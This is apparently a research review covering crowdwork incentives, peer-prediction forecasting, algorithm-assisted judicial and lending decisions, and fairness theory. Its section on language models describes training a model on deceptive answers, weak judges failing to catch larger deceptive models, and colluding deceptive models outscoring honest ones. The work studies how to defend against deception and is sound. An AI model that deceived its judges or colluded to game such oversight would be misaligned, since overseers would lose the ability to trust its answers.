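Workers whose bonus stayed at 32 cents did not do detectably better than those whose bonus stayed at 4, but changing the bonus did affect performance. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved between tasks by 49 more clicks, or 0.3 more differences found, than those who stayed at 4. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents lost 64 clicks, or 0.76 differences, relative to those who stayed at 32. In a regression, each extra cent of change added about 1.7 clicks, while the level of the second bonus had no significant effect.

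Yin and colleagues suggest that workers treat the first payment as an anchor for what the task is worth and judge the second payment against it. The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because the study excluded people who misremembered the change, and someone who doesn't notice a raise is unlikely to respond to it.

The experiment had no group without a bonus, so it could not show whether bonuses improve work. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) included such a group. Vaughan, a former postdoc in Harvard's economics and computer science group, was a co-author. A thousand workers searched an article for 20 spelling errors inserted by the researchers, for a base payment of 50 cents. Some could earn another dollar by finding 75 per cent of the errors that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than those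 who were not offered one.

Workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more errors. Ho and colleagues' explanation is that even a fixed payment partly rewards quality, because employers on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work and pay nothing. In support of this, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors if they knew that finding a single error would guarantee the base payment.

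Across four kinds of task, bonuses helped only where workers who spent more time produced better work, and only if the bonus was large enough. Ho and colleagues suggest that Yin's smallest bonus, 4 cents or four times the base payment, may already have drawn workers' maximum effort. That would explain why larger fixed bonuses made no difference. But workers already at maximum effort could not have clicked more after a raise, as Yin's did, so anchoring fits both results better.

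### Forecasts of real events

Peer-based scores can estimate a forecaster's quality before the event happens. Juntao Wang, Liu and Chen applied five such scores, including surrogate scoring rules, to past forecasting data in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2021). They combined only the forecasts of the top-scoring 10 per cent of forecasters. According to Lehmann, this slightly improved accuracy in many of the datasets. One was from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, where the method also beat a demanding benchmark.

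All five scores performed about equally well, so the gains do not depend on the details of surrogate scoring. Because the study used forecasts that people had already made under other incentives, it shows that the scores can identify skilled forecasters, but not whether paying people based on their scores would make them more honest or careful.

In another study that Lehmann reviews, Karger and colleagues (2021) tested payment directly. They gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. One group learned that it would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusual accuracy. This group was more accurate than people on a flat fee, and not significantly less accurate than people scored on the outcomes. But participants may have assumed that the superforecasters were close to the truth, so the method might work less well among forecasters of equal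 skill.

The evidence on markets that settle without an outcome is weaker. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) had people trade with play money on the share of black balls in an urn. Markets that paid according to their own closing price were as accurate as ordinary ones, but few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have understood the difference. In a smaller experiment with 78 people, such markets were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones. Neither experiment tested the payment formula that Srinivasan, Karger and Chen later designed.

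In one round of Replication Markets, the project that used surrogate scoring on scientific claims, the organisers found that about a third of the surveys came from a coordinated attack. Surrogate scoring is vulnerable to this because forecasters can score well by agreeing with each other, even if they are wrong, as can also happen when they all copy the same article.

### Language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to language models. Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, but a weaker judge may miss a stronger model's mistakes or deceptions. The paper's method instead rewards an answer for helping to predict other models' answers.

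The mechanism comes from Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu (2023), so Chen's group deserves only part of the credit. Yu also worked with Zheng and Chen on the limits of peer prediction with many questions.

The scheme gives models three roles. A "source" and a "target" answer the same question, and an "expert" estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source's score is

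log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Suppose the expert first gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2. If the expert raises this to 0.4 after seeing the source's answer, the source scores log 2, or about 0.69. If the expert lowers it to 0.1, the source scores −0.69, and if the expert leaves it unchanged, the source scores zero. Each model takes a turn as source and as target. A logarithmic scoring rule can reward the expert for accurate estimates. If all the models share the same beliefs about how their answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher average score.

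For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions on subjects from mathematics to law. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and the method never used the correct answers. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

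In tests of whether scores could separate honest from deceptive answers, language-model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert relies more on the source's answer than a strong one, which can often work out the answer alone. An honest source therefore helps a weak expert more, and a deceptive source harms it more.

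The advantage does not hold for every task or pair of models. Qiu and colleagues compared scores with the correctness of individual answers. Peer prediction's best correlation was 0.19, using an expert with 500 million parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, its correlation was −0.16, while a judge of the same size reached 0.24. The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to much stronger ones.

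The theorems cover only the case where one model answers dishonestly while the others answer honestly, so they do not rule out collusion. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

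## Experiments on decisions made with an algorithm's advice, and the dispute over fairness

Between 2018 and 2020, Chen and her student Ben Green ran three online experiments on how people make decisions when an algorithm gives them a forecast. They called this "algorithm-in-the-loop", because a person makes the decision and the algorithm only advises. Their main example was the risk assessment, a statistical prediction that many American courts show to judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The experiments used simple algorithms, similar to those courts used at the time, which worked from five to seven facts about each person.

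### Predictions about defendants and borrowers

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 workers on Mechanical Turk to estimate the chance that a defendant, if released, would miss a court date or be arrested again. Each worker judged 25 real defendants. Courts had released all of them, so the researchers knew what had happened. Some workers saw only a short profile giving the defendant's age, alleged offence, criminal record, race and gender. Others also saw an estimate from an algorithm that did not use race or gender. Workers earned bonuses for accuracy under the squared scoring rule described earlier.

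The advice raised the workers' average score from 0.756 to 0.786, where 1 is perfect, but the algorithm alone scored 0.807. Workers with advice wrongly rated 14.8 per cent of the defendants who caused no trouble as likely violators, compared with 17.7 per cent for workers without advice and 10.1 per cent for the algorithm.

Green and Chen also measured how far the advice moved people towards the algorithm's estimate. If workers without advice estimate 40 per cent, the algorithm estimates 50 and workers with advice estimate 47, the advice has moved people 70 per cent of the way. When the algorithm's estimate was lower than people's own, it moved them about 60 per cent of the way for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, it moved them 68 per cent of the way for Black defendants and 54 per cent for white defendants (*p* = 0.02). Workers also gave estimates above the algorithm's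 in 30 per cent of cases with Black defendants and 22 per cent with white defendants.

Green and Chen called these differences "disparate interactions". The differences arose partly because workers raised their risk estimates for earlier arrests and convictions, which the algorithm had already taken into account and which were more common among the Black defendants.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports a second experiment, in which Green and Chen tested whether presenting the algorithm's advice differently would help. They recruited 1,156 people to judge defendants and 732 to judge loan applicants, and each person judged 40 cases. The table gives average scores.

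| What participants saw | Defendants | Loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Profile and algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Profile and prediction, then the true outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Profile, then the prediction after a first answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Explaining the prediction, or filling it in as the default answer, made no significant difference. Learning the outcomes made people less accurate. An outcome is always yes or no, and after seeing the first one many participants began to answer 0 or 100 per cent, which the squared rule penalizes heavily when wrong. Answering alone first helped, partly because people learned from the algorithm as they went. Even their first answers about defendants scored 0.772 on average, well above the scores of people who never saw a prediction.

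About 32 per cent of the defendants in the sample violated the terms of their release. Someone who answered "30 per cent" for every defendant would have scored about 0.78, slightly more than people who saw the plain prediction. Much of the benefit of the advice may therefore have come from correcting people's estimates of how common violations are.

Participants could not tell how well they or the algorithm were doing. More confident people did not perform better in any condition. Green and Chen also made ten comparisons to test whether people relied more on the algorithm when its predictions were better, and found that they did in only one. Some of this failure is unsurprising, because most participants never learned any outcomes. But those who did were no better at evaluating the algorithm, and judges wait much longer for such feedback.

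The racial differences persisted in every presentation of the prediction. With the plain prediction, advice to raise an estimate moved people 50 per cent of the way towards the algorithm's for Black defendants and 12 per cent for white ones. Asking people for their own estimate first cut this gap from 38 percentage points to 7. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the smaller one measures movement from each person's own first estimate. However, the racial gap in how far final estimates differed from the algorithm's also shrank, from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6.

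### From predictions to decisions

A judge must weigh the risk of release against the defendant's liberty, and an accurate prediction does not determine how much weight each should get. Supporters of risk assessments usually assume that the advice improves the prediction without changing how judges weigh risk against liberty. Green and Chen (2021) tested this assumption in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* with 2,140 participants, who considered either pretrial release or government loans for home improvements.

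The researchers needed to know how risky each case seemed to the person deciding it, but asking would have drawn attention to risk. They therefore asked three-quarters of the participants only for decisions and the rest only for predictions. They used the average prediction for each case, with or without advice, as an estimate of the risk that decision makers perceived.

For loans, the advice cut the average perceived risk from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent. The rejection rate stayed at 22 to 23 per cent, although it should have fallen too. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent had an 8.7 per cent chance of rejection without the advice and an 18.8 per cent chance with it. Green and Chen estimated that this extra caution raised the rejection rate by 8.3 percentage points.

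When people judged defendants, the advice made them more sensitive to differences in risk. It reduced the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent, and raised it by 8.7 points for one with a perceived risk of 60 per cent. This greater sensitivity reduced detention overall for both races, but more for white defendants, so the estimated racial gap grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

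The loan result could also reflect inattention. People who made predictions earned a bonus for accuracy, while people who made decisions received a flat fee and may have taken less notice of the algorithm. If so, they would have kept rejecting applicants at the old rate, which would have appeared as caution in the analysis. Inattention is a poor explanation for the result on defendants, because people who ignored the algorithm should have looked less sensitive to the risks it revealed.

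### What judges do

The obvious objection to all three experiments is that the participants were online workers, not judges. Green and Chen replied that judges show many of the same biases as other people. They also cited an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one.

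Evidence from real courts is more informative, and it suggests judges follow the advice much less than online workers do. Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in pretrial decisions in 2011. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 per cent of defendants, but the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, before falling back. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing tool. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed early data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw the risk assessment in only some cases. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

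Judges in several states have also mostly overridden recommendations to release, whereas online workers in the first experiment went below the algorithm's estimate slightly more often than above it. One likely reason is that an online worker loses only a few cents for a mistake, while a judge who releases someone dangerous can face public blame.

The evidence on race is mixed. Judges in Broward County, Florida, punished Black defendants more than white ones for falling into a higher risk category, much as the online workers responded more strongly to high scores for Black defendants. One study of Kentucky found no effect on racial disparities, but another, by Alex Albright (2019), found that disparities grew because judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. Imai and colleagues found little effect on racial differences in Wisconsin.

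The sharpest disagreement is over accuracy. In a later analysis of the Wisconsin trial, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that replacing the judge with the risk assessment would have made decisions less accurate. In Green and Chen's experiments, the algorithm did better than people, but those people had only the information given to the algorithm, plus the defendant's race and gender. A judge can also read the case file and hear from lawyers.

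### Stated accuracy and trust

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, compared people who had read different figures for a model's accuracy, which none of Green and Chen's experiments did. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 workers predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again. After each prediction they saw a model's answer and could change their own. Some groups read that the model had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of the time on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. All groups saw the same predictions from the model. Halfway through, everyone learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80 per cent.

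People who had read the higher figures followed the model more often. When people initially disagreed with the model, the stated figure explained about 6 per cent of the variation in how often they switched to its answer. That share fell to 1.4 per cent after they had seen the model's actual score.

In the second experiment, the model scored just 55 per cent for some workers. Afterwards, their trust in it did not differ detectably between those who had first read a stated accuracy of 60 per cent and those who had read 90. In the third experiment, which compared stated accuracies of 50 and 90 per cent, the higher figure still raised trust after a score of 55. People generally trusted the model more if it had done better than they had. These results suggest that people can respond sensibly to a clear summary of a model's record.

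He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's accuracy but did not necessarily improve how they relied on the system.

### Advice that makes people think first

Later designs have drawn on the benefit of having people answer alone first. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), Gali Noti and Chen tested a system that uses a person's own prediction to determine when advice is likely to help, and offers it only then. This improved decisions more than giving advice on every case. People using the system raised fewer false alarms about Black defendants than the algorithm alone, but missed more violations.

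Language models let people argue with the advice. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), which Yin co-wrote, tested a system that used a language model to talk with people about graduate admissions when they disagreed with a separate prediction model. People relied on this system more appropriately than on a conventional one that explained its predictions. But fluent answers can mislead. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had people compare products using either a language model or an ordinary search engine. The language model saved time, but people often accepted its mistakes. Highlighting doubtful statements in colour helped them notice errors.

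*Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) tested criticising the person's reasoning instead of presenting the model's. Participants predicted house prices, chose the facts that supported their answer and stated their confidence. A model trained on house sales then calculated how likely the answer was given those facts alone, and how that probability would change if the person added or dropped a fact.

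Suppose someone is 76 per cent confident that a house sold for a high price because it is large and in good condition. The model's estimate is 67 per cent, or 78 per cent when the three bedrooms are included. The system first prompts the person to say how the bedrooms would change their own confidence. It shows the model's 11-point increase only after they answer, along with the change in the actual sales data, so that they can check the model too.

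Compared with more traditional forms of advice, this reduced over-reliance, meaning people followed fewer wrong predictions. The reduction was mainly among people who were more educated or knew more about housing or AI. However, people also rejected more correct predictions and found the task more demanding. Both changes in reliance may be partly because the system withholds the model's price prediction, which makes the prediction harder to follow whether it is right or wrong.

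### Green's case against human oversight rules

After the first experiments, Green turned from measuring how people use algorithms to criticising the policies behind them. In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green (2020) argued that focusing on making algorithms fair narrows the debate about justice, and that even a "fair" algorithm can reinforce discrimination.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, allowed judges to use a risk assessment called COMPAS at sentencing, but required a warning about its limits and told courts to use discretion. Green argued that such rules only work if people can recognise the algorithm's mistakes, and that experiments, including his own with Chen, show that they usually cannot. In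 his view, the rules make a flawed algorithm seem safe and let its makers and the agency that bought it shift blame to the official who failed to catch an error. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to show that its use is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, then submit this evidence for public approval.

The best reply is that some officials do catch an algorithm's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline whose software sometimes displayed the wrong risk score because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike Green and Chen's participants, the staff had other information about the case.

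This evidence counts against a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it is compatible with Green's proposal, since an agency could use such evidence to justify its system. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when nobody has tested the oversight. Green would delay the algorithm. A defender of current rules could answer that delaying it also does harm if officials make worse decisions without it.

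### Hu on fairness rules and race as a cause

Lily Hu's work with Chen began with formal models of fairness. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2020), Hu and Chen studied rules that limit the gap between groups' outcomes, and proved that tightening such a rule can leave both groups worse off, including the one it is meant to protect.

In a simplified example, a lender uses one credit-score cut-off for two groups of 100 applicants, and approves 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. A new rule limits the gap between the two groups' approvals to 10. The lender could meet it by lowering the cut-off to approve 95 and 85, but would lose money on the extra loans, so it raises the cut-off and approves 30 and 20. This halves the gap, but also halves the number of loans each group receives.

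The theorem shows only that this can happen, and it leaves out how people respond to the rule over time, which can reverse the conclusion. Hu and Chen's earlier paper, *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2018), models a labour market in which employers must hire equally from both groups for temporary jobs. Workers from the disadvantaged group then have more reason to invest in skills, their group's reputation improves, and eventually the rule is no longer needed. Under some market conditions, everyone ends up at least as well off as they would if hiring ignored group membership.

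Both models take the groups as given, an assumption that Hu questions in philosophical work. Many statistical tests for discrimination check whether a woman would have received the same decision if she had been a man and certain other things had stayed the same. In university admissions, for instance, a researcher might separate the direct effect of an applicant's sex from its effect through the applicant's choice of subject. The method depends on modularity, the assumption that each of these causal links can change while the others stay the same.

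In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that expectations about which subjects suit women are part of what being a woman means in a society, not just effects of a separate trait. Similarly, a banknote's power to buy things is part of what makes it money, so it makes little sense to ask what money would do without that power. On this view, researchers cannot identify discrimination by isolating the effect of "sex alone". They first need a moral and social account of which differences in treatment are wrong.

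The objection applies to one of Green and Chen's results. After adjusting for criminal record and other factors, they found no significant relationship between a defendant's race and how far workers departed from the algorithm's estimate. A conventional reading is that workers reacted to the record and not to race. Hu's argument implies that the adjustment cannot settle whether that is so, because being treated as a likely criminal, including by the police, is part of what it means to be Black in the United States. Green and Chen also counted reactions to the record as a form of indirect bias.

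The objection is weaker against experiments that send employers identical job applications under different names. These experiments change a signal of race and record how employers respond, so they do not need to isolate race itself. Deciding whether the response is discrimination still requires an account of what the name means to employers and why it is wrong to treat applicants differently because of it.
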